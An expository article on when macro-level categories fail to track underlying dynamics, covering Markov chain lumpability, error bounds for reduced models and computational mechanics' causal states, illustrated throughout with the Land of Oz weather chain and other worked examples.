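# When Macro-Level Categories Fail to Track Underlying Dynamics

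## What is a macro-level category?

A macro-level category is a group of a system's detailed states that a broader description treats as one. "Twenty degrees" covers very many arrangements of the molecules in a room, "rain" covers many states of the atmosphere, and "neuron" leaves out almost everything about the individual cell. Nobody could describe or predict much without such categories, but people mostly choose them for convenience, because an instrument registers them, the eye can pick them out, or the language already has a word for them. A category chosen this way may leave out differences that affect what the system does next. Physicists, mathematicians and complexity researchers have all studied this mismatch, and they share a small vocabulary for it.

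### States and partitions

A *microstate* is a complete description of a system at the finest level considered. For a dilute gas of N molecules, it is a list of 6N numbers, three for the position of each molecule and three for its momentum. A *macrostate* is a set of microstates that count as one state in a less detailed description, such as all the gas's microstates with a temperature of 20 degrees.

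The macrostates of a description normally form a *partition*, which means that they do not overlap and together leave nothing out. In *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?*, Werndl and Frigg require this of the regions into which macrostates divide a gas's possible microstates. Months partition the days of the year, but "musicians" and "teachers" do not partition a town's residents, since some people are both and most are neither. One partition is a *refinement* of another if it divides the other's groups into smaller ones without crossing their boundaries. Days refine months, but weeks do not, because a week can straddle two months.

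*Coarse-graining* maps microstates to fewer macrostates, as when a form asks for age in whole years. Atay, Banisch and colleagues (2018), in *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics*, stress that this map is many-to-one, unlike a change of coordinates, which preserves all the information. Ages of 30.2 and 30.9 both become 30, so a reader of the form cannot recover the exact age.

### Chance and information

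Much of the theory concerns systems that move at random from one state to another. In a *Markov chain* the odds of each next state depend on the present state alone. Given the present, the past adds nothing to the prediction of the future, and this is the *Markov property*. LibreTexts' *Introduction* to the subject illustrates it with the weather in the Land of Oz, an example from Kemeny, Snell and Thompson. Oz never has two nice days in a row, and its *transition matrix*, the table of odds with one row for each present state, is this:

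| Today | Rain tomorrow | Nice tomorrow | Snow tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Snow | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Repeated multiplication of the matrix by itself gives forecasts for later days. By the sixth day, to three decimal places, today's weather no longer makes any difference: the odds are 0.4 for rain, 0.2 for a nice day and 0.4 for snow. These numbers are the chain's *stationary distribution*, the set of probabilities that a further step leaves unchanged. (For rain: 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.4.)

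*Entropy* measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and the weather on a distant day in Oz has about 1.52. *Mutual information* is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another: I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X left once Y is known. In Oz, the uncertainty about tomorrow's weather is 1.5 bits after rain or snow and 1 bit after a nice day, which averages 1.4 bits in the long run. Knowing today's weather therefore reduces uncertainty about tomorrow's by only about 0.12 bits.

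### Two ways to group states

An *observational category* is a group of states that give the same measured value. A *dynamical category* is a group of states or histories that give the same probabilities for the future of the variables someone has chosen to predict.

Physicists often define macrostates by what an observer can measure. *Macroscopic states and operations* (Bai, Buscemi and colleagues, 2025), for instance, defines macroscopic states as those that an observer can infer solely from the outcomes of macroscopic measurements. A thermometer groups the microstates of a gas by the height of its mercury. Many microstates correspond to each height, and if the thermometer is reliable, the sets for different heights do not overlap. A pressure gauge groups the same microstates differently.

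In *How macrostates come about?*, Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó argue that there is no general reason why the groups of states an instrument distinguishes should match the groups that appear in the laws of thermodynamics. They build on Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker's book *The Road to Maxwell's Demon* (2012). The interaction between instrument and system fixes the first grouping, while interactions inside the system fix the second. The two coincide, or nearly coincide, only as a contingent fact. One can imagine a world in which gases obey the same laws but no physical process such as thermal expansion makes a thermometer possible. The laws the paper discusses mostly relate quantities at a single moment, such as temperature, pressure and volume, but the argument also applies to predictions, since what an instrument is sensitive to need not match what determines the system's later behavior.

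Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* gives the simplest case of a mismatch over time. A particle moves along a line at constant velocity, and an observer records only its position at each tick of a clock. If the particle is now at position 10 and moves one unit per tick, the next reading will be 11 if it is moving right and 9 if it is moving left. The observational category "at position 10" contains both microstates, and the observer cannot tell them apart from the present reading.

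An observer who records only the position of a particle moving at constant velocity needs the previous reading as well as the present one to predict the next. A particle that is at 10 now and was at 8 one tick ago has a velocity of 2 and will next be at 12. In general, the next position is twice the present one minus the previous one. Because the past adds to the prediction, the sequence of positions lacks the Markov property. If the observer also records velocity, the present position and velocity determine the next pair, and earlier readings add nothing. The particle moves the same way in both cases, so whether the sequence has the Markov property depends on which variables the observer records.

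The same is true of random processes. In *Remarks on Non-Markov Processes*, van Kampen (1998) describes a random walker that repeats the direction of its last step with probability p and steps back with a smaller probability q. The walker's present position isn't enough to give the probabilities of its next position, but its present and previous positions together are. Van Kampen concludes that whether a physical process is Markov depends on the variables used to describe it, and he considers variables that make it Markov rare: "Non-Markov is the rule, Markov is the exception."

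### When a category fails

A category fails to track the dynamics when its members' futures differ in ways that matter to the question asked. Let x and x′ be two states in the same category, and let F be the future of the variables of interest. The category fails if P(F|x) differs from P(F|x′).

In the gene model of inheritance that LibreTexts presents, an animal carries two copies of a gene, each of type G or g. GG and Gg animals often look the same, and only gg animals look different. If a breeder always chooses Gg mates, a GG animal will never have gg offspring, because it passes a G to each one, while a Gg animal will have them a quarter of the time. The observational category "looks dominant" includes both GG and Gg animals, although the difference between them will show in their offspring.

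An animal's ancestry gives some information about its genes that its appearance does not. Suppose the breeder continues for many generations, each time choosing one offspring at random and mating it with a Gg partner. The line settles at one quarter GG, one half Gg and one quarter gg. If an animal in the line looks dominant but its parent in the line was gg, the animal must be Gg, and the chance that its own offspring is gg is 25%. If that parent also looked dominant, the animal may be GG, and the chance falls to 15%. To someone who sorts animals by looks alone, grandparents therefore seem to affect the young directly, even among parents that look the same. In fact, the offspring's chances depend only on its parents' genes.

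Under this definition, whether a category is adequate depends on the question asked. If the breeder's rule changes so that the partner is always GG, every offspring looks dominant, whatever the other parent was, and the category "looks dominant" is adequate for predicting looks. It still fails to predict gene pairs, because a GG animal has only GG offspring, while half of a Gg animal's offspring are Gg. Shalizi and Moore make a similar point about two sound descriptions of a fluid. A global average will hardly ever predict the density at a particular spot, and a map of local densities has far more detail than anyone needs to predict the average.

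Read strictly, the definition would rule out almost every useful category. If the microstate determines the future exactly, as in classical mechanics, then any remaining uncertainty at the macro level means that some members of a category have different futures. There are two common ways to relax the standard. One is to compare histories of observations instead of microstates, and to ask only whether something the observer could have recorded would improve the forecast. The other is to tolerate small discrepancies. Atay and colleagues allow for levels of description that are only approximately self-contained, and measure how far the macro-level rule departs from what the microstates actually do. How much departure is acceptable depends on what the forecast is for.

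### Error, vagueness and lost detail

Measurement error is a separate problem. A faulty thermometer that reads 21 degrees in a 20-degree room puts the microstate in the wrong group, and a better thermometer fixes this. In the example of the moving particle, the reading of 10 was exact, and a ruler with finer marks would still not have shown which way the particle was going. Shalizi and Moore assume exact, noiseless observations throughout, as a simplification, so the mismatches they analyse cannot come from noise.

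A macro-level category can be precise and still fail to track the underlying dynamics. Observers can agree on whether every animal "looks dominant", yet GG and Gg animals will still have different offspring. Vagueness is a separate problem. "Heavy rain" has no sharp boundary, so two observers may disagree about a particular afternoon. For such cases, Gömöri and colleagues suggest a weaker notion of macrostate, in which readings support only a statistical inference about the system, and they keep it separate from their main account.

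Every coarse-graining loses detail, but the loss matters only if that detail would have helped predict the macro-level dynamics. Atay and colleagues split the mutual information between successive microstates into four terms, one of which is irrelevant to the macro-level dynamics. The irrelevant part can be huge. For a cubic centimetre of argon at fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, Shalizi and Moore put the entropy of the microstate at 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits and the entropy of the internal energy, the one macroscopic quantity still free to fluctuate, at 33.3 bits. Recording only the energy therefore discards almost all the information about the microstate. Yet the present energy leaves just 4.4 bits of uncertainty about the energy a millisecond later, and in their treatment earlier readings of the energy would not reduce that uncertainty. By contrast, recording an object's position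 without its velocity discards only one number, but that number is needed to predict where the object will be next.

A measurement can also draw too many distinctions. The rod-shaped molecules of a nematic liquid crystal tend to line up, and they behave the same when turned end for end. An experimenter who did not know this might record their average direction as an arrow, and would find that it pointed one way or the opposite way purely by chance. The extra distinction wastes effort, but it does not hide a difference in what happens next, so it is not a failure in the sense defined above.

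### Where the question arose

Coarse-graining goes back to Ludwig Boltzmann's nineteenth-century work on gases, and *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy* (2019) lists later uses in fluid dynamics, chemical engineering and field theory. Statistical mechanics textbooks commonly define a macrostate as the set of microstates that share the values of a few macroscopic observables. This definition doesn't explain why one set of observables should be better than another.

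Mathematicians approached the subject through Markov chains, which A. A. Markov began studying in 1907. In *Finite Markov Chains*, a textbook first published in 1960, Kemeny and Snell (1976) considered merging the states of a chain, either to shrink a very large model or because only the broad outcome is of interest. The merged process may no longer be a Markov chain, in which case the usual methods do not apply to it. Their test for *lumpability* determines whether it is still one.

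In 1989 James Crutchfield and Karl Young founded computational mechanics, which derives categories from observations. It groups together all the histories that lead to the same prediction about the future, and calls each group a *causal state*. In *What Is a Macrostate?* (2024), Shalizi and Moore use the theory to argue that good macrostates in physics are groups of this kind.

The study of causal emergence asks whether a macro-level description can have stronger causal relations than the micro-level one beneath it. It began in 2013, when Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi published *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*. They scored simple model systems by effective information, which measures how much knowing a system's present state reduces uncertainty about its next one when every present state is equally likely. In some systems the score was highest at a macro level,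 even though the micro-level mechanisms completely determined the macro level's behavior.

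## When does grouping states preserve the dynamics?

Kemeny and Snell's condition for lumpability concerns only the transition matrix: all states in a group must have the same total probability of moving to each other group. For any groups K and L, and any two states i and j in K,

Σ P(i,m) = Σ P(j,m), with both sums over the states m in L.

These shared totals become the transition probabilities of the smaller chain. Two states can split their probability among the members of L differently and still meet the condition, because the broader description doesn't distinguish those members.

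In the Land of Oz, a nice day follows rain with probability 1/4 and follows snow with probability 1/4. Rain and snow can therefore merge into "bad weather", and the smaller chain is this:

| Today | Bad tomorrow | Nice tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Nice | 1 | 0 |

Grouping nice and snowy days as "not raining" does not preserve the dynamics, because rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 but a snowy day with probability only 1/4. Suppose someone in Oz records only whether it rained. A dry day right after rain is equally likely to be nice or snowy, so the chance of rain the next day is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.375. If the second day is also dry, it is nice with probability 1/5 and snowy with probability 4/5, since Oz never has two nice days in a row. The chance of rain then falls to 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1/4 = 0.300. After a third dry day it is 0.321, and it then settles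 near 0.317. The length of the dry spell helps to predict rain, so the record of wet and dry days lacks the Markov property.

### Strong, weak and exact lumpability

A chain that meets the Kemeny-Snell condition is *strongly lumpable* for that grouping. The merged process is then a Markov chain for every starting distribution, always with the same transition probabilities. A chain is *weakly lumpable* if the merged process is a Markov chain for at least one starting distribution. *Weak Lumping of Left-Invariant Random Walks on Left Cosets of Finite Groups* (Crane, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2024) studies the difference with card shuffles. The microstate is the order of the whole deck, and an observer sees only the top card.

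Suppose someone stacks a king, a queen and an ace in random order and keeps moving the bottom card to the top. An observer who has seen only the queen on top can't tell whether the king or the ace comes next, but one who saw the king just before the queen knows it will be the ace. The previous top card helps predict the next one even when the current one is known, so the top cards don't form a Markov chain.

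If each step moves a randomly chosen card to the top, the next top card is equally likely to be any card in the deck, whatever the deck's current order, so the grouping is strongly lumpable.

Moving the top card to a random position is different, because the next top card is often the one that was second, which depends on the order of the deck. An observer who knows the deck's starting order can use the top cards seen so far to help predict the next one. If the deck starts in random order, the top cards seen so far give no information about the order of the cards beneath, and the sequence is a Markov chain. This property is called *exact lumpability*. Given the present group, the earlier groups carry no information about which member of it the chain occupies. Strong lumpability is the same property with time reversed, so that the exact member carries no information about which groups come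 later.

Either property is enough for weak lumpability, but a chain can be weakly lumpable with neither. In one of the shuffles that Crane and colleagues construct, a four-card deck starts as queen, jack, ace, king, and a coin toss decides whether to swap the middle two. The later top cards then form a Markov chain. They don't without the coin toss, because if the queen is on top after both the first and second shuffles, the jack cannot come next, but it could if only the second result were known.

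Testing for weak lumpability takes more work than comparing totals because it involves every possible history of groups. Each history gives a distribution over the members of the present group, and all histories that end in the same group must give the same odds for the next group. Leonid Gurvits and James Ledoux showed how to check this with linear algebra. For a chain of N states, their procedure collects a full set of linearly independent distributions in at most N − 1 rounds.

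If the chain can get from any state to any other, testing the stationary distribution is enough, because a grouping that fails from there fails from every starting distribution. C. J. Burke and Murray Rosenblatt proved in 1958 that if the chain is also *reversible*, meaning that in the long run it looks statistically the same forwards and backwards, then any grouping that works from the stationary distribution is strongly lumpable. Oz is reversible. In the long run, 0.4 × 1/4 = 10% of days are rainy days followed by a nice one, and 0.2 × 1/2 = 10% are nice days followed by a rainy one. The other pairs balance too. Since the "not raining" grouping is not strongly lumpable, it fails from every starting distribution.

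How a chain starts matters in another way when the chain cannot reach all its states. Crane and colleagues describe a pentagon with corners labelled 0 to 4 that either stays put or makes a fifth of a turn at each step. The label at the top counts down if the pentagon's front faces the observer and up if its back does. In either case, the labels form a Markov chain. But an observer who doesn't know which side is showing learns it from the first change of label and can use that to predict later labels. The current label alone is then not enough to predict the next one as well as possible, as with the moving particle whose velocity nobody records.

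### A Markov macro level can hide differences

Weak lumpability leaves room for a category that passes any test for the Markov property while its members behave differently. Consider this chain, with states 2 and 3 merged into a group:

| Now | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The stationary distribution is 2/7 for state 1 and 5/14 each for states 2 and 3. The columns for states 2 and 3 are identical, so every step that ends in the group is equally likely to end in either state. An observer who sees only the group must give the two states equal odds, whatever came before. The chance of leaving the group is therefore (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2, and no record of past macrostates would improve that forecast.

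Yet state 2 leaves with probability 0.4, and state 3 never leaves at the next step. Anyone who could see the microstate would forecast better, and the advantage lasts for a while:

| Chance of being in state 1 after | From state 2 | From state 3 | Forecast from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.400 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Two steps | 0.320 | 0.200 | 0.260 |
| Three steps | 0.296 | 0.260 | 0.278 |

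The chain is exactly lumpable but not strongly lumpable. Whenever it is in one of the merged states, 2 or 3, the chance that it has just come from state 1 is 0.2, but where it is likely to go next depends on which of the two it is in. The starting distribution must also give states 2 and 3 equal probability. If the chain starts in state 3, the chance of leaving the merged pair is 0 at the first step and 0.2 at every later one.

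This category is good enough for any forecast by someone who only ever sees the groups. It still fails the definition in the previous section, because P(F|x) differs between its members. No amount of data on the macrostates alone can reveal this difference. Atay and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring informational closure, a condition that implies the Markov property but is not implied by it.

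### Symmetry as a source of groupings

Many lumpable groupings come from symmetry. If some renamings of the microstates leave every transition probability unchanged, then the states that these renamings turn into one another form lumpable groups. For example, swapping "rain" and "snow" leaves the Oz matrix unchanged, so the two can be lumped together as "bad weather".

Atay and colleagues apply the idea to agent-based models, which simulate many individuals who follow simple rules. Suppose four people each prefer tea or coffee, and at each step a randomly chosen person copies the preference of another. There are 16 microstates but five possible counts of tea drinkers. If everyone is equally likely to copy everyone else, the people are interchangeable and the count is lumpable. With two tea drinkers, the count rises or falls with probability 1/3 each, regardless of which two people drink tea.

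If the four people sit in a circle and copy only their neighbours, the number of tea drinkers is no longer enough to predict how that number will change. When the two tea drinkers sit side by side, half of all neighbouring pairs disagree, so the count changes with probability 1/2. When they sit opposite each other, every pair disagrees, so the count is certain to change. The count is as easy to observe as before, but it now groups together arrangements that have different chances of changing it.

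Symmetry between states is sufficient for grouping them, but not necessary. In a three-state Markov chain with transition matrix rows (0.45, 0.30, 0.25), (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and (0.30, 0.20, 0.50), states 1 and 2 both move to state 3 with probability 0.25, so grouping them preserves the dynamics. They are not symmetric, because state 1 stays put with probability 0.45 and state 2 with 0.50, so swapping them would change the matrix.

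### The eigenvector test

Checking a proposed grouping is easy, but there may be far too many to check. Three states allow five partitions and eight states allow 4,140. Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup (2007), in *A Dual Eigenvector Condition for Strong Lumpability of Markov Chains*, give a way to read candidates off the transition matrix. The method uses its right eigenvectors. A right eigenvector gives every state a score, chosen so that the expected score after one step is a fixed multiple of the present score. That multiple is the eigenvalue. Oz has three eigenvectors:

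| Eigenvalue | Rain | Nice | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1/4 | 1 | −4 | 1 |

On a rainy day, for example, the expected value of the last score tomorrow is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × (−4) + 1/4 × 1 = −1/4.

A grouping into M groups preserves the dynamics if there are M independent eigenvectors whose entries are equal within each group. Combining rain and snow into "bad weather" leaves two groups, "bad weather" and "nice". This grouping preserves the dynamics because the eigenvectors with eigenvalues 1 and −1/4 both have equal entries for rain and snow. Combining nice and snow into "not raining" also leaves two groups, but it fails because only the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 has equal entries for nice and snow.

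The test works because M independent eigenvectors that are constant on the M groups can be combined to give any score that is constant on each group. One such score is 1 for every state in some group L and 0 for all other states. Its expected value after one step is a combination of the same eigenvectors, so it is also constant on each group. That expected value is the probability of moving into L, so the result is the Kemeny-Snell condition. Conversely, if the grouping is lumpable, any eigenvector of the smaller chain becomes an eigenvector of the full chain when every microstate is given the score of its group. The theorem assumes that the matrix has a full set of independent eigenvectors and no eigenvalue of zero. The second assumption does not restrict the result, because giving every state some extra chance of staying put removes the zeros and leaves the lumpable groupings unchanged.

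An earlier test by Donald Barr and Marlin Thomas used left eigenvectors and required finding sets of entries that add up to zero, which is much harder than spotting equal entries.

### Several groupings can pass

Nilsson Jacobi and Görnerup apply their test to an eight-state chain from community ecology and list ten groupings that pass. Two are trivial because one keeps all the states separate and the other merges them all. The other eight can't all be ordered from fine to coarse, since one merges states 1 and 2 but keeps 3 and 4 apart, and another does the reverse.

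If two lamps flicker independently, each according to its own Markov chain, then the state of the left lamp is a lumpable description of the pair, and so is the state of the right lamp, but neither partition refines the other. In a system that never changes, every partition is lumpable.

Passing the test is weak evidence that a category is the right one, because a single group containing every state always passes but predicts nothing of interest. The condition rules out groupings whose future depends on details they leave out. The choice among the remaining groupings depends on what someone wants to predict.

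### Groupings that almost work

Few real systems satisfy the Kemeny-Snell condition exactly. Grouping states into blocks often comes close when movement is common within blocks and rare between them. If every state has at most a 2% chance of leaving its block in one step, two states in the same block differ by at most 2 percentage points in their chance of moving to any other block.

Suppose a fly lives in a house with two rooms, and each minute it is either near the door between them or away from it. When it is near the door, it has a 2% chance of crossing and ending up near the door on the other side. If it doesn't cross, it is equally likely to be near the door or away from it a minute later. Grouping by room fails the test because the fly's chance of leaving is 2% when it is near the door and zero when it is away. But if we know which room the fly is in now, its earlier rooms hardly matter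 for predicting where it goes next. A fly that has just crossed has a 2% chance of going straight back, and after another minute in the room its chance of leaving is 1%, whichever rooms it was in before.

How much harm does such an imperfection do over many steps? Michel and Siegle (2024), in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains*, compare the true probabilities of the microstates with those that a reduced model gives. The reduced model tracks the groups, and it assumes a fixed split of each group's probability among its members. Let eₖ be the total absolute difference between the two sets of probabilities after k steps, which can be at most 2. If the reduced model is itself a Markov chain, then

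eₖ ≤ e₀ + kδ,

where δ is the largest error that a single step can add. In matrix form δ = ‖ΠA − AP‖∞, where P is the full transition matrix, Π is the matrix for the groups, and each row of A holds the assumed split for one group. The product AP moves the split forward by the true dynamics. ΠA moves the groups forward and then applies the assumed split again.

At each step, the true dynamics carries the old error forward, which can shrink it but cannot enlarge it, and the step adds a new error of at most δ. The bound therefore grows linearly with the number of steps. For the first step, the bound cannot be lowered in general, because whenever δ is above zero and the splits contain no negative weights, some starting distribution produces an error of exactly δ.

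If δ is zero and the initial distribution matches the assumed split within each group, the reduced model recovers the microstate probabilities as well as the group probabilities. Exact lumpability gives this result with the right split. Strong lumpability may not, because it guarantees correct forecasts only for the groups.

"Not raining" in Oz shows how cautious the bound can be. In the long run a third of dry days are nice and two thirds are snowy. With that split, the reduced model gives a 1/3 chance of rain after any dry day, and δ is 1/6. Starting from a rainy day, the actual error falls while the bound rises:

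| Days ahead | Actual error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.333 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.500 |

These forecasts are all made on the rainy day. Someone who makes a new forecast each day from the wet-or-dry record gets no such improvement. The reduced model still gives 0.333 after either one or two dry days, but the correct values are 0.375 after one and 0.300 after two.

In this example the model's long-run distribution is exactly right even though δ isn't zero. Michel and Siegle also construct a case where the error in the long-run distribution, 0.351, is larger than δ, 0.344. A small δ means one more step barely changes the model's long-run distribution, which doesn't guarantee that the distribution is close to the true one.

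### When errors fade and when they grow

The straight-line bound doesn't account for the way earlier errors shrink over time in many systems. Any two rows of the Oz matrix overlap so much that an existing error shrinks to at most a quarter of its size each day. Each day also adds at most 1/6 of new error, so the total never exceeds (1/6)/(1 − 1/4) = 2/9, however long the forecast.

Michel (2025), in *Wasserstein error bounds for aggregations of continuous-time Markov chains*, develops this idea for chains that can change state at any moment. The error measure is the *Wasserstein distance* W, the least average distance over which probability would have to move to turn the forecast into the truth. Putting probability on a neighbouring state therefore counts as a smaller mistake than putting it on a remote one. The bound has the form

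dW/dt ≤ m − κW.

Here m is the rate at which the reduced model adds new error, and κ is a lower bound on the chain's *coarse Ricci curvature*, the rate at which two distributions move towards each other under the true dynamics. If κ is positive and the initial error is zero, W never exceeds m/κ. If κ is zero, the bound is mt, which grows linearly. If κ is negative, distributions can move apart, and the bound grows exponentially. This exponential growth made the bounds useless over long periods in several examples that Michel took from the literature.

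When blocks are nearly separate, the error bound can be much larger than the actual error. Two flies in different rooms, both away from the door, cannot be in the same place a minute later, so a bound based on one-step forgetting is no better than the straight-line bound. Here δ is 0.01, so after 100 minutes the bound on the error is 1. The actual error stays below 0.02 for a fly that starts with equal chances of being near the door and away from it.

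A bound can also be tighter if it concerns one question instead of the whole distribution. *Harmonic-Mean Aggregation of Continuous-Time Markov Chains with Reachability Error Bounds* (Hu, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) bounds the error in the probability of reaching a goal within a given time, with all results proved in the proof checker Lean. Differences between the members of a group affect this bound only if the members lead to groups with different chances of reaching the goal.

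The example has a group made up of states 1 and 2, plus a goal and a dead end outside the group. It runs in continuous time, so rates replace probabilities, and the average wait in a state is 1 divided by the total rate of leaving it. State 1 moves to the goal at rate 1 and to state 2 at rate 1. State 2 moves to the goal at rate 6 and to the dead end at rate 2. The average wait is 1/2 in state 1 and 1/8 in state 2, so the method weights the states 4/5 and 1/5. This gives the group a rate of 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 6 = 2 to the goal and 1/5 × 2 = 2/5 to the dead end.

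Starting from state 1, the true chance of ever reaching the goal is 1/2 + 1/2 × 3/4 = 7/8. The reduced model gives 2/(2 + 2/5) = 5/6, an error of about 0.042. The formula gives a long-run error bound of 0.125, three times the actual error. Apart from a pass through the transition rates, the computation uses only the smaller chain, which matters when the full chain is too large to solve.

A reduced model doesn't have to consist of groups. Michel and Siegle prove their bounds for any smaller linear model, including ones in which every original state contributes to every variable, with positive or negative weights. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (Sonnentag, 2025) presents an algorithm that computes such models. When the algorithm's model reproduces the chain without error, no smaller linear model can do so. In tests, the algorithm found usable reductions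 for some chains where a method restricted to Markov chains found none, but it usually took much longer to run. Such a model can forecast well, but its variables are weighted mixtures of the original states, which a person wouldn't recognise as categories.

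## Which categories does the dynamics itself define?

A test for lumpability checks whether a proposed grouping preserves the dynamics. Computational mechanics instead derives the groups from a record of observations. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield set out the definitions and proofs in *Computational Mechanics* (2001).

### Building causal states

Suppose a lamp repeats the sequence red, red, green without end, and an observer notes its colour once a minute. At any moment the observer can cut the record into a past and a future. Two pasts a and b belong together if they give the same probabilities for every possible future:

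P(future | a) = P(future | b).

Each complete group of such pasts is a causal state. The observer can build the groups in stages by looking further ahead each time. At one minute ahead, pasts that end in green belong with those that end in green and then red, because red comes next in both cases. Pasts that end in two reds form a separate group, because green comes next. Looking two minutes ahead splits the larger group, because a past ending in green is followed by two reds, while a past ending in green and then red is followed by red and then green. Looking further ahead produces no more splits. The lamp has three causal states but only two colours, and the observational category "red" covers two of the states.

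A coin that someone tosses again and again has just one causal state, because every past gives the same forecast.

An observer who has just started watching may not know which causal state the process is in. Someone who has seen a single red minute can't tell whether it was the first red or the second, so red and green are equally likely to come next. After one more minute the observer knows the causal state and never returns to this uncertain state. *What Is a Pattern in Statistical Mechanics?* (2026), which applies the theory to rows of magnetic spins, calls such states transient and the ones that keep coming back recurrent. The rest of this section is about recurrent states.

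### Why no other grouping does better

Causal states group together pasts that give identical forecasts, and they predict the future as well as the whole past does. Discarding part of the past can never improve a forecast on average, and usually makes it worse. But this grouping discards only details that don't affect the forecast, so the uncertainty about the future stays the same.

Causal states are also the coarsest grouping that predicts this well, because a coarser one would have to join pasts with different forecasts. Suppose rain is certain after one past and impossible after another, and the two are equally common. An observer who can't tell them apart has to forecast a 50% chance of rain, which adds one bit of uncertainty. Smaller differences add less uncertainty, but always some, because a mixture of different distributions has a higher entropy than those distributions have on average.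 Any grouping that predicts as well as the whole past must therefore keep the causal states separate, except for pasts with zero probability, though it may subdivide them.

Finally, the sequence of causal states has the Markov property, even if the sequence of observations doesn't, because the present causal state and the next observation together fix the next causal state. If two pasts are in the same state and "red" is added to both, the longer pasts must also share a state. Otherwise they would give different odds for some later sequence, so the original pasts would have given different odds for "red, followed by that sequence" and could not have been in the same state. So once the present state is known, earlier history has no influence on which state comes next.

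The *ε-machine* of a process consists of its causal states and the transitions between them. For each pair of states and each possible observation, it gives the probability that the process, starting in the first state, produces that observation and moves to the second. The lamp's ε-machine is a ring of three states. Each state leads to the next with probability 1, and the three transitions are marked red, red and green.

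A causal state is used for prediction and need not be a cause in the everyday sense. If someone changes "red" to "green" in the observer's notebook, the observer's forecast will change but the lamp won't. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) points out that causal states are the best predictors available, but that they support conclusions about interventions only if the observer sees the whole system or the observed probabilities would still hold after an intervention.

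### Memory and foresight

Two quantities describe how much a process retains from its past. *Statistical complexity*, C, is the entropy of the causal state, which is the average number of bits an observer needs to keep track of it. *Predictive information*, E, is the mutual information between the whole past and the whole future.

The lamp's three states are equally common, so C is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. E is the same, because the current state determines the entire future. The fair coin is completely random, with one bit of entropy per toss, but its C and E are both zero because past tosses don't help predict later ones. Statistical complexity therefore does not measure randomness.

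E can never exceed C, but it can be much smaller. If two causal states have similar forecasts, the observer still has to use memory to tell them apart, but this improves prediction only a little. In a Markov chain where each state has its own forecast, the observed state is the causal state, and E = C − h, where h is the average uncertainty about the next state given the present one. For the full weather in Oz, this gives E = 1.52 − 1.40 = 0.12 bits.

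### The dry spells of Oz

The wet-or-dry record of Oz lacks the Markov property, but one can work out its causal states by hand. On a rainy day the observer knows the weather exactly, so nothing before the last rain can improve the forecast. To forecast from a dry day, the observer needs the chance x that the day is nice rather than snowy.

Rain follows a nice day with probability 1/2 and a snowy day with probability 1/4, so the chance of rain tomorrow is x/2 + (1 − x)/4 = (1 + x)/4. The chance of another dry day is therefore (3 − x)/4. Tomorrow can be nice only if today is snowy, and then with probability 1/4, so the chance of a nice day tomorrow is (1 − x)/4. If tomorrow does turn out dry, the chance that it is nice is

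x′ = (1 − x)/(3 − x).

The day after rain, if dry, has x = 1/2. Repeating the calculation gives this:

| Dry days so far | Chance today is nice | Chance of rain tomorrow | Share of all days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rain today) | 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.286 | 0.321 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.263 | 0.316 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.317 | 0.041 |

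The values of x approach 2 − √3, about 0.268, alternating above and below it. Each extra dry day shrinks the gap to a little over a quarter of its size but never closes it, so no two lengths of dry spell give the same forecast. The record therefore has infinitely many causal states, one for rain today and one for each length of dry spell, even though it has only two values and comes from a chain with only three states.

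Marzen and Crutchfield (2014) prove a general version in *Informational and Causal Architecture of Discrete-Time Renewal Processes*. A renewal process is a series of events separated by gaps whose lengths are independent of one another, like the dry spells in Oz. Its causal states are the counts of time steps since the last event. The number of states is finite only if the gaps have a maximum length, or if the chance of an event eventually stops changing with the count or settles into a repeating cycle. In Oz, that chance approaches a constant but never reaches it.

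The same paper gives the formula for the complexity. If w(n) is the chance that at least n dry days follow a rainy one, and μ is the average number that do, then

C = −Σ pₙ log₂ pₙ, where pₙ = w(n)/(μ + 1).

Here pₙ is the share of days with exactly n dry days so far, listed in the last column of the table. For Oz, μ = 1.5 and C is about 2.66 bits. The companion formula for predictive information gives about 0.024 bits, so an observer of the wet-or-dry record has to store about 2.66 bits of memory to remove that much uncertainty about the future.

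Observers who keep different records of the same weather end up with different categories:

| Record | Causal states | C (bits) | E (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, nice or snow | 3 | 1.52 | 0.12 |
| Bad or nice | 2 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Wet or dry | infinitely many | 2.66 | 0.02 |

The "bad or nice" record comes from a lumpable grouping, so its two values are its causal states. The "wet or dry" record has more causal states than the full weather, even though it contains less information. Shalizi and Moore remark that if a detailed measurement is its own causal partition, the causal states of a coarser measurement can't be finer than those of the detailed one. Oz is a counterexample. The full weather has only three causal states, but the wet-or-dry observer treats a nice day differently depending on whether it is the first dry day or the third. This observer can't see that the day is nice and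 needs the length of the dry spell as a clue, which is unnecessary for someone who sees the full weather.

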